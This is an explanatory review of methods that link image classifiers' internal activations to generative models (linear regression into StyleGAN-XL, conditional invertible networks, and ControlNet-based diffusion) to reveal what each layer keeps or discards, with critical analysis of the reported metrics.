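The stitch has to undo a generator and a classifier, both of them deep and non-linear, so it isn't obvious that a single matrix could do the job. It could if both ends encode the same attributes in a linear way. Suppose that each attribute k of an image, such as ear length, can be read off the activation as a weighted sum pₖ·r, and that raising it by one unit always moves the style code by the same vector dₖ. Then

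w = b + Σₖ dₖ (pₖ·r) = b + (Σₖ dₖ pₖᵀ) r,

which is a linear map, however complicated the networks in between are.

Both conditions are plausible. ResNet-50 computes its class scores as weighted sums of r, so training pushes it to make class differences linear in r. For the generator, *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), which introduced the mapping network, measured how much the image changes along paths through the random input space and through the space of w. It found w "perceptually more linear" than the random input.

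Asperti and Tonelli had already fitted linear maps between the latent codes of different face generators, in one case from only 150 images, and the maps largely preserved pose, colours and background (*Comparing the latent space of generative models*, 2022). Badrinath, Bhalla and colleagues extended the test to more kinds of generator and concluded that two codes can be stitched together when attributes can be read linearly from both (*All Roads Lead to Rome?*, 2024).

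Wehrheim and colleagues checked their own two spaces in two ways, each time with examples from five randomly chosen ImageNet classes and over 100 repetitions. In the first, they used k-means, an algorithm that groups points without seeing their labels, to sort the examples into five clusters. They scored the match between clusters and classes with the Adjusted Rand Index, which is based on how often the two agree about whether a pair of images belongs together. The index is corrected for chance, so random clusters score about 0 and a perfect match scores 1. For example, suppose one cluster contains two pugs and a Chihuahua, and another contains a second Chihuahua. The clusters and classes agree on three of the six pairs, but clusters of these sizes would average three by chance, so the index is 0. The activations and the style codes separated the classes to a similar degree on this index.

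The second check was representational similarity analysis, which compares two spaces without matching up their coordinates. For every pair of images, Wehrheim and colleagues measured the similarity between their activations and between their style codes, first using correlation and then Euclidean distance. They correlated the two sets of similarities and found high agreement.

These checks are better evidence of how classes differ than of what varies within a class. With five random classes, say a fungus, a truck and three animals, the two lists will agree well if images of the same class are close together and all others are far apart, even if pose and fur colour barely match. The style codes are almost certain to separate classes, because the mapping network takes the class as an input.

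Part of the agreement may also come from StyleGAN-XL's training. Sauer and colleagues initialised its class vectors with the average features that EfficientNet, another ImageNet classifier, computes for each class. Their discriminators also took as input the features that pre-trained classifiers computed from the images. So the style codes may resemble ResNet-50's activations partly because classifiers helped shape them. This doesn't harm the stitch, but a generator trained without classifiers might be harder to link to ResNet-50.

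Dado, Papale and colleagues (2024) ran a more independent test in *Brain2GAN*. They fitted the same kind of regression to recordings from a macaque's visual cortex while the monkey looked at 4,000 images from StyleGAN-XL. On 200 new images, the predicted codes produced pictures that resembled what the monkey had seen. In a further analysis, the researchers left out one class at a time and concluded that the method does more than recognise the class. No classifier had shaped the monkey's neurons, so a linear link to w doesn't depend entirely on shared training.

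### Sending an image around the cycle

Wehrheim and colleagues tested the fitted stitch by sending newly generated images through a full cycle:

w → I → r → w̃ → Ĩ.

StyleGAN-XL makes the image I from w, ResNet-50 turns I into r, the stitch predicts w̃ from r, and StyleGAN-XL makes a second image Ĩ from w̃. Wehrheim and colleagues measured the mean squared error between w and w̃, and compared I with Ĩ in MoCov2, a test network trained on images without labels. In the supplement, they add the pixel distance and LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference, for 1,000 new codes. The error in w was close to zero and significantly lower than for randomly selected images, and the image comparison was consistent with this.

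An error close to zero is hard to interpret unless we know how much w varies. A mean squared error of 0.01 would be excellent if each number in w had a standard deviation of 1, but with a standard deviation of 0.1, always predicting the mean would do as well. The random images give a rough scale for the error, but if they mostly show other classes, a stitch could beat them just by getting the breed right. The average code for the same class would be a harder baseline, and would show whether the stitch also recovers details such as ears, coat and pose. This matters because Wehrheim and colleagues later change single units and interpret the effect on such details.

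Closeness in w also doesn't guarantee closeness in the picture. For natural images, Dado and colleagues' predicted codes had a cosine similarity of 0.80 with the true ones, but the similarity between the pictures was only 0.25 in the deepest VGG16 layer they compared. A clean picture is even weaker evidence of a match. When Badrinath and colleagues stitched various encoders to a GAN trained on faces, every output resembled a face, even when the encoder had kept little of the original. The image comparisons in the cycle test are therefore more informative than the error in w, though none of these measures tests faithfulness to r.

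### Non-linear stitches and other classifiers

If the true relation were strongly curved, a more flexible stitch should do better. Wehrheim and colleagues trained two alternatives, both small networks with one hidden layer and a ReLU. The first minimises the squared error in w, as the regression does. The second adds a penalty for errors along the ten directions in which w varies most:

L = ‖w̃ − w‖² + λ‖Uᵀw̃ − Uᵀw‖²,

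where the columns of U are those ten directions. These capture much of the visible variation, so the penalty favours errors that are harder to see.

All three stitches performed about equally well for ResNet-50, AlexNet and IP-IRM, a variant of ResNet-50 whose training is meant to separate features. This is better evidence for a linear map than the clustering is, because it tests the map itself. But it doesn't show that r determines w, because all three stitches would miss any detail that r lacks.

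DenseNet-201 was the exception, as the non-linear stitches gave better results than the linear one. Wehrheim and colleagues note that it has the largest representation of the four. That size may explain the result even if the relationship between the representation and the latent code is linear. Averaged over the grid, its last layer would have 1,920 channels, fewer than ResNet-50's 2,048, so they probably used the full 7 × 7 grid, which has 94,080 numbers. Five classes provide only 25,000 pairs. With more unknowns than examples, least squares can fit the training pairs perfectly and still predict new ones badly.

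### Generated pairs or real photographs

Herdt and colleagues had no correct StyleGAN2 inputs to train against, so they needed gradients through both networks. Generated pairs provide exact targets, so the fit needs no gradients. For five classes, it takes 25,000 forward passes through each network and one matrix calculation, which is much less computation than Herdt and colleagues' training.

The drawback is that the fit doesn't use the generator, so two errors of the same size in w count equally, even if one changes the dog's breed and the other is invisible. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2020) made this objection to encoders that predict a GAN's latent code from an image in *In-Domain GAN Inversion for Real Image Editing*. They compared an encoder trained on generated images paired with their latent codes with one trained on photographs to predict codes from which the frozen generator could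 reconstruct them. The second encoder reduced the mean squared pixel error from 0.507 to 0.062 for faces and from 0.455 to 0.071 for towers. It was also trained with a different loss and a discriminator, so the improvement can't be attributed to the photographs alone.

*Feature-Style Encoder for Style-Based GAN Inversion* (2022) reports that encoders trained only on photographs give results that look worse than generated images, and suggests that these encoders never learn what the generator's own codes look like. Its encoder is therefore trained on both photographs and generated images. A linking network could in principle be trained on both too, but a photograph has no known w, so training would again require gradients through the generator.

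Wehrheim and colleagues use only generated images in their analyses and say that the method isn't yet ready for real ones, because generators don't capture the full diversity of real data. Asperti and Tonelli had earlier found that StyleGAN couldn't reproduce many photographs of celebrities. For StyleGAN-XL, Sauer and colleagues searched directly for the code that best reproduces each photograph in ImageNet's validation set. The reconstructions scored 13.5 decibels on average, which corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 21% of the full brightness range. A better search might lower this error somewhat, but a linear stitch is unlikely to find better codes than a search that compares its results with the photograph itself. Sauer and colleagues came close to exact copies only by also fine-tuning the generator around each code, which means the generator was no longer frozen.

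### Similar classes and pooled activations

Wehrheim and colleagues fit the stitch to a few similar classes at a time. Most of their analyses use five dog breeds, and they repeat these analyses with four kinds of fungus and six kinds of bird. They could include more varied classes, but they expect the stitch would then capture coarse differences at the expense of fine ones. If the training set contains both dogs and trucks, most of the variation in w is between the two groups, so a single matrix reduces the squared error most by fitting that difference. A stitch fitted to dogs is therefore a local approximation, and its weights may not work for trucks.

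The classifier and generator can be trained on different images. Wehrheim and colleagues also linked classifiers of gender and ethnicity to a StyleGAN-XL trained on a different set of faces, and the generated pictures still showed recognisable facial features.

Wehrheim and colleagues say their method doesn't extend to vision transformers because the style code has no spatial layout. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and keep a vector for each, so their activations encode both what is in the image and where it is, whereas each number in the style code can affect the whole image. ResNet-50 avoids the problem by averaging over its spatial grid just before the layer they read. Wehrheim and colleagues suggest extending the method to earlier convolutional layers, but those layers still have their grids, so the same problem probably arises there. Herdt and colleagues' stitch suits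 such layers better because it carries the grid over into the generator.

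## Stitches that return many images for one activation

Wehrheim and colleagues' regression returns one latent code for each activation. But many images can share an activation, especially in a deep layer, and each has its own code. A map that minimises squared error returns the average of those codes, which may not be the code of any real image. A stitch that draws a different code each time avoids this averaging and lets a researcher compare many reconstructions of one activation to see which properties of the image vary.

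### Why a single answer is an average

Suppose that two equally common images produce exactly the same activation, and that their latent codes are −1 and +1. The stitch receives only the activation, so it must return the same number a for both. Its average squared error is

½(a + 1)² + ½(a − 1)² = a² + 1,

which is smallest at a = 0. If −1 is the code of a cat facing left and +1 the code of the same cat facing right, 0 might produce a cat facing forwards, or something that isn't a cat at all.

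Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder averages pixels, so its uncertainty appears as blur. An average code is harder to spot, because the generator may still turn it into a sharp picture. The average code can also be far from every code the generator was trained on. For example, a vector of 128 independent random numbers, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, nearly always has a length close to √128, or about 11.3, but the average of many such vectors has a length close to 0.

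Perera and colleagues' flow-matching model can return either an average or a sample from the same trained network, so the two can be compared directly. If the model reaches the image in one step instead of many, it should in theory produce the average latent code. Perera and colleagues tried both on activations from ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional classifier. The one-step pictures were closer to the originals pixel by pixel, at 21.87 decibels compared with 20.78 for pictures sampled with 20 evaluations of the network. But their FID was worse, at 50.75 compared with 4.19. They were also less faithful to the original activation. The cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between that activation and the picture's own was 0.105, compared with 0.052 for the sampled pictures.

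### A residual for what the activation leaves open

Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, give the stitch a second input. Alongside the activation z, it takes a residual v, a vector of random numbers that stands for whatever z leaves open about the latent code w. The stitch τ combines the two:

w = τ(v | z).

In the cat example, negative values of v could give −1 and positive values +1. *Network-to-Network Translation with Conditional Invertible Neural Networks* (2020), by the same three researchers, extended the method to other pairs of networks.

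For a given z, the residual v must correspond one to one with the code w, so that z and v together fully determine w. The residual must also be statistically independent of z. Otherwise τ could copy v straight into w without using z, and the samples would not depend on the source network.

The architecture of τ, a conditional invertible neural network, guarantees the one-to-one correspondence. It consists of 20 blocks. Each block splits its input into two halves, a₁ and a₂, and computes

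b₁ = s₁(a₂, h) · a₁ + t₁(a₂, h)

b₂ = s₂(b₁, h) · a₂ + t₂(b₁, h).

Here a small network summarizes z as h, and the functions s and t are ordinary networks. Suppose a₁ is 3, a₂ is 5, and s₁ and t₁ output 2 and 1. Then b₁ = 2 · 3 + 1 = 7. To go back, the block first recovers a₂ from b₁ and b₂. It then feeds a₂ into s₁ and t₁ again, gets the same 2 and 1, and computes (7 − 1)/2 = 3. The block never has to run s and t backwards, so they can be as complicated as the task requires. A fixed shuffle in each block mixes the entries so they all eventually influence one another.

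This stitch is far more flexible than a matrix. With the layer sizes that Rombach and colleagues list, τ has on the order of 100 million weights, while Wehrheim and colleagues' regression has about one million.

### The loss, term by term

Training uses pairs of an activation z and the correct code w for the same image. Running τ backwards gives v = τ⁻¹(w | z), and the loss for one pair is

ℓ = ½‖v‖² + (N/2) log 2π − log |det J|,

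where N is the number of entries in w, and J is the matrix of derivatives of v with respect to w. If v follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every entry, ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability density that τ assigns to the correct code.

The term ½‖v‖² is small when the correct code corresponds to a v near zero, where random draws are most likely. The middle term is constant. The last term contains |det J|, the factor by which τ⁻¹ stretches the volume around w, and it lowers the loss when the stitch spreads different codes apart. Without it, τ⁻¹ could shrink every code to almost zero and reach the lowest possible loss without learning anything about the images.

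The simplest possible stitch, w = σv, shows how the terms balance. For the codes −1 and +1, v is −1/σ or +1/σ, and −log |det J| equals log σ. Leaving out the constant, the loss is:

| σ | ½v² | log σ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | −0.69 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.82 |

The best value is σ = 1, the true standard deviation of the two codes.

The two papers print the loss slightly differently, and each version contains an error. In *Making Sense of CNNs*, t stands for the inverse map τ⁻¹, and the constant is missing a factor of ½, which doesn't affect training. The main text of *Network-to-Network Translation* omits the logarithm in front of the determinant, which would change where the loss is smallest. For codes at −2 and +2, the minimum would be at σ = 4 instead of the correct σ = 2. The derivation in the supplement includes the logarithm, so the omission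 is almost certainly a misprint.

A stitch that only rescales v would still produce codes near 0 most often, and 0 is the average it should avoid. The blocks of the real stitch can reshape the distribution so that most negative values of v land near −1 and most positive ones near +1. But because τ is continuous, a few values of v around zero must still produce codes in between, so an occasional incoherent sample is to be expected.

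The loss also has no lower bound if the codes take only a few exact values, because τ⁻¹ can then stretch the space around those values without limit. Rombach and colleagues prevent this by adding a little random noise to the codes.

### Keeping the residual independent of the activation

The loss also pushes v towards independence from z. To see why, let q(v) be the standard normal distribution and p(v | z) the distribution of residuals that τ⁻¹ actually produces for a given activation. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only if they are identical. Averaged over all activations, it is

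KL(p(v | z) ‖ q(v)) = average of ℓ − H(w | z),

where the entropy H(w | z) measures how uncertain w remains once z is fixed. This depends on the data and the two frozen networks, so training can't change it. Lowering the loss therefore lowers the divergence by the same amount.

The same average divergence also splits into two parts:

I(v; z) + KL(p(v) ‖ q(v)).

I(v; z) is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing v reduces uncertainty about z. The other part of the divergence can't be negative, so the divergence is at least as large as the mutual information. For example, if v revealed which of two equally common activations an image had, the mutual information would be at least log 2, or about 0.69. The loss would then be at least 0.69 above its minimum, and further training could lower it by removing that information from v.

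A practical weakness of the bound is that H(w | z) is unknown for real images, so the final loss doesn't show how close the divergence is to zero. The residual of a trained stitch may still contain some information about z that can't be detected from the loss alone.

### Drawing the samples

After training, a researcher makes reconstructions in four steps:

1. Run the source network on an image to get z.
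2. Draw v from the standard normal distribution.
3. Compute w = τ(v | z).
4. Run the generator on w to get the picture.

Repeating steps 2 to 4 gives more images for the same activation. Properties that z determines should stay the same in all of them, and properties to which the layer is invariant should vary.

Each layer needs its own stitch. Rombach and colleagues' public code can train a stitch for any of nine points in a ResNet, from the input image to the class probabilities. Training needs no gradients from the source network or the generator. They report that it takes less than a day on one graphics card and estimate that it uses 14.4 kilowatt-hours, compared with 1,260 for training BigGAN.

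### An autoencoder and BigGAN as generators

Rombach and colleagues use the decoder of an autoencoder as the generator in most of their experiments. They trained the autoencoder on 211,306 images of animals and reused it, unchanged, with a ResNet-50 classifier and the segmentation network DeepLabV2. For faces, they trained another autoencoder of the same design on photographs of celebrities.

The autoencoder's encoder supplies a correct code for any photograph, so the stitch can learn from real images, which Wehrheim and colleagues' regression could not. It also does not need the gradients through the generator that Herdt and colleagues needed. But the code has only 128 numbers, while a 128 × 128 image with three colour channels has 49,152 values. Any detail the autoencoder drops is missing from w, so no stitch can show whether the source network kept it.

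BigGAN has no encoder, so Rombach and colleagues train the stitch on images that BigGAN generates. In one experiment they link BigGAN to BERT, a language model used here to turn a sentence into a vector. They draw a BigGAN code w, generate its image, caption the image with another model, and pass the caption through BERT to get a matching sentence vector z. The code consists of 140 random numbers and a 128-number class vector. The class vector takes only 1,000 exact values, one per class, so they first blur it with a small autoencoder. The stitch can then supply the class vector itself, whereas Herdt and colleagues had to leave the label out.

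On captions from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, the generated pictures had an FID of 30.63, compared with 32.64 for the best earlier text-to-image system that had an FID score in the comparison. On NeurIPS's review page for *Network-to-Network Translation with Conditional Invertible Neural Networks* (2020), a reviewer objected that FID doesn't reliably show whether a translation is accurate. The objection is sound, because FID compares the pictures only as a set.

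### Image quality at different depths

The same caution applies to Rombach and colleagues' comparison on AlexNet. They retrained Dosovitskiy and Brox's 2016 decoder, which returns one picture per activation, on the same animal images and with a decoder design similar to their own. The FID scores for the two methods were:

| AlexNet layer | Invertible stitch | Retrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth convolutional layer | 23.6 ± 0.5 | 25.2 |
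| First fully connected layer | 24.3 ± 0.7 | 24.9 |
| Second fully connected layer | 24.9 ± 0.4 | 27.2 |
| Class scores | 26.4 ± 0.4 | 36.1 |
| Class probabilities | 27.4 ± 0.3 | 352.6 |

The stitch has the lower score at every layer, but the gap is small until the class scores. The jump to 352.6 probably has little to do with invariance, because the step from class scores to probabilities loses only a constant added to all the scores. In exact arithmetic, the two layers therefore hold almost the same information. But most of the probabilities are tiny, and a decoder may fail to learn from numbers that small.

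The stitch's steady scores show only that its pictures stay realistic, not that they are faithful to the activations.

Rombach and colleagues tested the averaging argument more directly on the segmentation model by replacing the invertible network with an ordinary one that returns a single code. Both kinds of stitch worked for early layers, where only a narrow range of images fits each activation. For a deeper layer, the ordinary network no longer reflected the variety of possible images. For the last layer, it returned an average picture without a meaningful subject, while the invertible stitch still produced coherent animals. One of the NeurIPS reviewers thought this experiment was important enough to move from the supplement to the main paper.

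Wehrheim and colleagues got recognisable dogs from a deep layer with plain regression, probably because they fitted it to a few similar breeds at a time. The average of several dogs' codes can still be the code of a plausible dog. But a segmentation map that marks only where an animal is doesn't determine its species, colour or fur, and the average code over all the possibilities is much less likely to be usable.

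The segmentation model also shows how much can change between two neighbouring stages of a network. The sampled animals varied widely when Rombach and colleagues conditioned the stitch on the final map, which has one label per pixel, but much less when they used the scores from which the network picks those labels. The scores evidently still held information that segmentation doesn't need, such as the animals' colour.

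### Face recognition

FaceNet converts photographs of faces into vectors, placing photographs of the same person close together. Rombach and colleagues drew 250 samples for each of 100 face images at several FaceNet layers and measured how much the samples varied. The variance grew roughly exponentially with depth, and they conclude that FaceNet does most of its abstraction in its deepest layers. Pose in particular varied more at deeper layers, as expected of a network that should recognise a person from any angle.

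The variance is an average over the image, so it mixes different kinds of change. A slight turn of the head alters many more pixels than a new eye colour does, so the individual pictures are more informative than the curve.

One feature, glasses, stayed in place at every layer. If the person in the photograph wore them, they were still visible in the average of the samples. Rombach and colleagues conclude that FaceNet uses glasses to identify people, and call this a weakness, since people can take their glasses off. In a separate editing test, changing the glasses moved FaceNet's output further than changing hair colour, beard, age or smile. The samples alone would be weaker evidence, because a stitch can also add glasses based on other features of the face.

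FaceNet was trained only on human faces, but Rombach and colleagues also gave it animal faces, using a stitch trained on animals. Samples from layers before the last roughly preserved each animal's appearance, and samples from the last layer still resembled it somewhat. The features that distinguish human faces apparently also contain a good deal of information about dog and cat faces.

### A test with a known answer

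Nobody knows beforehand what a layer should discard from a real face, so Rombach and colleagues also used handwritten digits in random colours on randomly coloured backgrounds. The colours are unrelated to which digit is shown, so a good classifier does not need to keep them.

They saved SqueezeNet, a small classifier, at 20 points during its training and fitted a stitch to each version. To measure digit and colour separately, they used the kind of invertible network that Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020) introduced in *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations* to split a code into meaningful factors. After 4,000 training steps, the activation accounted for 38.44% of the variance in background colour and 2.57% in the digit factor. After 36,000 steps, it accounted for 2.76% and 36.08%, respectively.

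The samples for one activation changed accordingly. Early in training they had the right background with various digits, and later they had the right digit on various backgrounds. This is the most convincing check of the method in either paper, because the right answer was clear in advance and the stitch was not given labels that could have supplied it.

### Texture and shape

Earlier research found that ImageNet classifiers rely more on texture than on shape, and that training on stylised images, whose textures have been replaced by those of paintings, reduces this bias. Rombach and colleagues compared a standard ResNet-50 with one trained on stylised images, using samples from the layer just before the class scores.

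Both networks gave samples of the right kind of object for ordinary photographs, but only the network trained on stylised images did so for stylised pictures. For patches of pure texture, such as fur without an outline, samples from the standard network consistently showed whole objects of the matching class. The network trained on stylised images could also turn a sketch into a realistic picture of its subject.

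The generator was BigGAN, which has learned to produce little besides complete objects, so even an activation from a patch of fur has to become some complete object. The samples are therefore evidence that the activation for the patch resembles activations for the animal in the picture, but not that ResNet-50 represents a whole animal. The predicted labels would provide much of the same information, because the layer is only one matrix away from the class scores.

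### Following an adversarial attack

An adversarial attack changes a classifier's label for an image by altering the image too slightly for people to notice. Rombach and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel by a small fixed amount in whichever direction increases the classifier's error. After the attack, ResNet-101 labelled a Siamese cat as a mountain lion.

To follow the attack through the network, they didn't draw v at random. They computed it from the original photograph as v = τ⁻¹(w | z), and then combined it with the activation z* of the attacked photograph:

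w* = τ(v | z*).

Because v is the same before and after the attack, any change in the picture comes from the activation. Pictures decoded from successively deeper layers changed gradually from the cat towards the mountain lion.

The attack's disturbance, which eventually changes the label, must be present in every layer, even an early one whose picture still looks like the original cat, because later layers receive their input only through the earlier ones. The stitch was trained on ordinary photographs, and it evidently turns the slightly disturbed activation into almost the same picture.

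Rombach and colleagues also measured how invariant each layer is, as the share of the variance in w that comes from v:

share = average of Var(w | z) / Var(w).

If codes had a variance of 10 across all images and 5 for a typical fixed activation, the share would be 50%. They report these values for ResNet-101:

| Layer | Share of variance from v |
|---|---|
| Input image | 11.82% |
| Convolutional layer | 7.22% |
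| Layer labelled "fc" | 49.59% |
| Class scores | 84.77% |

The values for the input and the convolutional layer can't both be accurate. ResNet-101 computes the convolutional layer from the input, so that layer can't determine the code better than the input does. The gap of 4.6 percentage points must come from the stitches, perhaps because their small summary network extracts less from raw pixels than from activations. Differences of a few points between layers therefore mean little, but the rise to 49.59% and 84.77% is much too large to explain this way.

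Rombach and colleagues argue that growing invariance causes the vulnerability to attack. The evidence fits this, but invariance and the effect of the attack both increase with depth, so measurements from four layers of one network can't show that one causes the other.

### Invariances outside natural images

Rombach and colleagues deliberately restrict the samples to codes that are likely for the autoencoder's training images. This excludes the strange pictures that a pixel search can find, some of which match the activation just as well. The samples therefore show only part of a layer's invariance.

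Other methods search for "metamers", images that differ from a reference image but produce the same activation at a chosen layer. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirms that metamers for the late layers of a single network are unrecognisable to people. They become easier to recognise when the search has to satisfy several networks at once, which suggests that much of their strangeness comes from quirks of one network. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes a search that needs no gradients and finds different kinds of invariance depending on the layer it targets. The search gives similar results with only a small sample of a layer's units, so it might also work on recordings from a brain.

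A late layer of a face recogniser can be invariant both to the turn of a head and to changes that make the picture look like noise. Sampling through a generator reveals only the invariance to head turns. That suits a researcher studying how the network treats ordinary photographs, but someone looking for inputs that could fool it would need to search without the generator.

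## Stitching into a diffusion model

The stitches so far supply a hidden layer or a latent code, which the generator turns into a picture in one pass. A diffusion model builds its picture over many steps, so the activation has to influence each of them. *FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) connects a version of Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, to the last feature map of several image classifiers. In ResNet50, this map is the output of Layer4. Herdt and colleagues' linear stitch from the same layer produced tiger fur but no tiger.

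### Predicting the noise

A latent diffusion model works on the code w₀ that its autoencoder computes for an image. Training mixes this code with random noise ε. In the standard recipe, which *SCE-LITE-HQ* (2026) sets out, the noisy code at step t is

wₜ = √ᾱₜ · w₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε,

where ᾱₜ falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last. A network called the denoiser receives wₜ and t and predicts ε. Take a single entry with w₀ = 1, ε = −0.5 and ᾱₜ = 0.64. The noisy value is 0.8 · 1 + 0.6 · (−0.5) = 0.5. If the denoiser predicts −0.5, the original comes back exactly, as (0.5 + 0.3)/0.8 = 1. If it predicts 0, the estimate is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625.

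To generate an image, the model uses these predictions to remove the noise step by step. In the early steps, the denoiser sets the layout from a code that is almost all noise. Later steps add detail. In a text-to-image model, the denoiser also receives a prompt. It was trained on captioned images, so its predictions depend on the prompt.

A prompt is poorly suited to carrying a feature map, though. Perera and colleagues point out that every position in the denoiser's hidden grid receives the same prompt, so an activation supplied as a prompt would lose its spatial layout.

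### Adding to a frozen denoiser

Herdt and colleagues' stitch overwrites a hidden layer of StyleGAN2. Doing the same in a denoiser would discard what that layer had computed from the noisy code, which the denoiser needs to predict the noise. ControlNet, which Zhang, Rao and Agrawala introduced in 2023 to guide image generation with outlines or depth maps, adds its signal to the hidden layers instead.

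Stable Diffusion's denoiser is a U-Net. Its first half shrinks the grid, its second half enlarges it again, and skip connections carry grids from the first half straight across to matching layers in the second. ControlNet makes a trainable copy of the first half and leaves the original frozen. It then adds the copy's outputs to the skip connections, as *GAPS* (2026) describes. For one block F, with frozen weights Θ and copied weights Θ_c, *Text2Thermal* (2026) gives the result as

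y = F(x; Θ) + Z₂(F(x + Z₁(c); Θ_c)),

in slightly different notation. Here x is the block's usual input, c is the new condition, and Z₁ and Z₂ are 1×1 convolutions whose weights and offsets all start at zero.

Before training, Z₂ outputs zero whatever the copy computes, so y equals the original block's output. Randomly initialised weights would add noise to the hidden layers from the first step, and the copy would have to learn its task while that noise degraded the generator.

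Weights that start at zero can still be trained. For example, if y = k · a, with k = 0 and a = 3, the gradient of y with respect to k is a, or 3, so the first training step changes k. The gradient with respect to a is k, or 0, so the layers that feed into the zero convolution don't change in that step. From the second step on, k is no longer zero, so the copy trains as well.

### From a 7 × 7 grid to a picture

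FeatInv's generator is MiniSD, a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned for images 256 pixels wide. Its latent codes are 32 × 32 grids, which the first layer of its U-Net expands to 320 channels. ResNet50's last feature map is a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 channels, so the stitch has to convert a 7 × 7 × 2,048 array into a 32 × 32 × 320 one.

Neukirch and colleagues first enlarge the grid by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring vectors, whereas Herdt and colleagues' scaling copies them. A shallow convolutional network then converts the channels. The result has about three times as many numbers as the activation but no new information. It enters the ControlNet at the first block and so affects all the later ones.

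The shallow network and the ControlNet train together on the usual diffusion loss, with the activation z as an extra input:

L = average of ‖ε − ε_θ(wₜ, t, p, z)‖²,

where ε_θ is the predicted noise and p is the prompt. The average runs over training images, noise levels and random draws of ε. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes a common precaution in training a ControlNet: half of the prompts become empty text, so that the model has to rely on the spatial condition.

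Unlike Herdt and colleagues' loss, FeatInv's loss doesn't require running the source network on reconstructions, so training needs only the activation of each training image and can't exploit the network's quirks. High similarity between the activations of the original and the reconstruction is therefore better evidence for FeatInv than for a pixel search, even when the similarity is measured with the source network.

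Training still takes a lot of compute. Each step handles one noise level per image instead of the whole chain, but the gradient has to pass back through the frozen second half of the U-Net to reach the copy. At Stable Diffusion's standard sizes, a ControlNet has about 360 million weights, more than 300 times as many as Herdt and colleagues' Layer4 stitch. Neukirch and colleagues list the need to train a new ControlNet for every source network and layer as a limitation.

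Perera and colleagues trained their own flow model to invert one network using 68,410 images, which took 56 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics card. Training their version of FIA-Flow, the method from *What Your Features Reveal* (2025), took 103 hours.

After training, a researcher computes z for an image, draws random starting noise, runs the denoiser with the ControlNet attached, and decodes the final code into pixels. Different noise produces a different picture for the same activation, so the noise has the same role as Rombach and colleagues' residual v. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) runs a conditioned diffusion model backwards from a photograph to find the starting noise that would produce it, and treats that noise as the information missing from the frozen encoder's embedding, such as background and pose.

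### Spatial maps and pooled vectors

In the first version of the paper, from May 2025, Neukirch and colleagues reconstructed ten validation images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They measured faithfulness as the cosine similarity at each position of the feature map and took the median. (They also checked whether the classifier still gave the reconstruction the same label.)

The source networks were ResNet50, ResNet50B (a ResNet50 with a different training recipe), ConvNeXt, and SwinV2 (a vision transformer that keeps a spatial grid). For each network, one stitch received the full map and another received only the pooled vector, the average over all positions.

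| Source network | Similarity, full map | Similarity, pooled | FID, full map | FID, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 12.32 | 26.37 |
| ResNet50B | 0.50 | 0.14 | 18.58 | 37.44 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.61 | 0.18 | 7.14 | 31.01 |
| SwinV2 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 11.56 | 36.21 |

For photographs of zebras, the reconstructions from ConvNeXt's full map were sharp and realistic. Those from the pooled vector mostly showed only the general setting.

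Pooling ResNet50's map replaces 49 vectors with one, so a bird on the left and a branch on the right could give the same pooled vector as the reverse arrangement. The stitch therefore has no information about where things were, but the similarity score, apparently computed position by position for both kinds of stitch, counts correct content in the wrong place as an error. Comparing the pooled vectors instead would show whether the stitch had used the information it did receive. Wehrheim and colleagues generated images of recognisable dog breeds from the same kind of vector, so a similarity of 0.09 can't mean that the vector contains almost nothing.

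FID avoids this problem because it compares the pictures only as a set, but it also gets much worse with pooling. The pooled vector doesn't determine the picture's composition as the full map does, so the generator has to produce its own, and the results look less natural.

### Turning up the guidance

The quality of the pictures also depends on a setting called the guidance scale. At each step the denoiser makes one prediction with its condition, u_c, and one without it, u₀, and the sampler combines them. In the form that *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) uses, the combination is

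û = u₀ + γ(u_c − u₀),

where γ is the scale. At γ = 1 the result is simply the conditioned prediction. Larger values exaggerate the difference that the condition makes. If u₀ is 0.2 and u_c is 0.6, a scale of 1.75 gives 0.9 and a scale of 8 gives 3.4.

For ConvNeXt, Neukirch and colleagues got the best results from the full map at a guidance scale of 1.75, where both FID and cosine distance were low. Higher values oversaturated the colours and distorted shapes. The pooled stitch worked best near 8 and needed strong guidance to produce natural-looking images.

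A high guidance scale strengthens the input that is missing from u₀. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, that input is the encoder's representation, so guidance makes the picture follow the representation more closely. Neukirch and colleagues describe their method as using text guidance. If both predictions include the activation and only the prompt differs, a scale of 8 mainly strengthens the prompt, and the picture depends more on what Stable Diffusion learned from captions.

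At any scale above 1, the samples also no longer follow the distribution the model learned, and in practice they are usually more alike. So a researcher who draws 20 pictures at a scale of 8 and finds the same background in all of them can't conclude that the pooled vector encodes that background.

### Why ConvNeXt scores higher than ResNet50

Apart from small losses in the autoencoder and in resizing, a similarity below 1 reflects an error in the stitch's fit, measured by how strongly the source network reacts to that error. If the stitch had learned the distribution of images for each activation perfectly, every sample would have exactly the right activation, and the similarity would be 1 for every network. A network that discards more information would produce more varied samples, but they would be just as faithful. The scores of 0.61 for ConvNeXt and 0.40 for ResNet50 therefore don't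 show that ConvNeXt retains more information.

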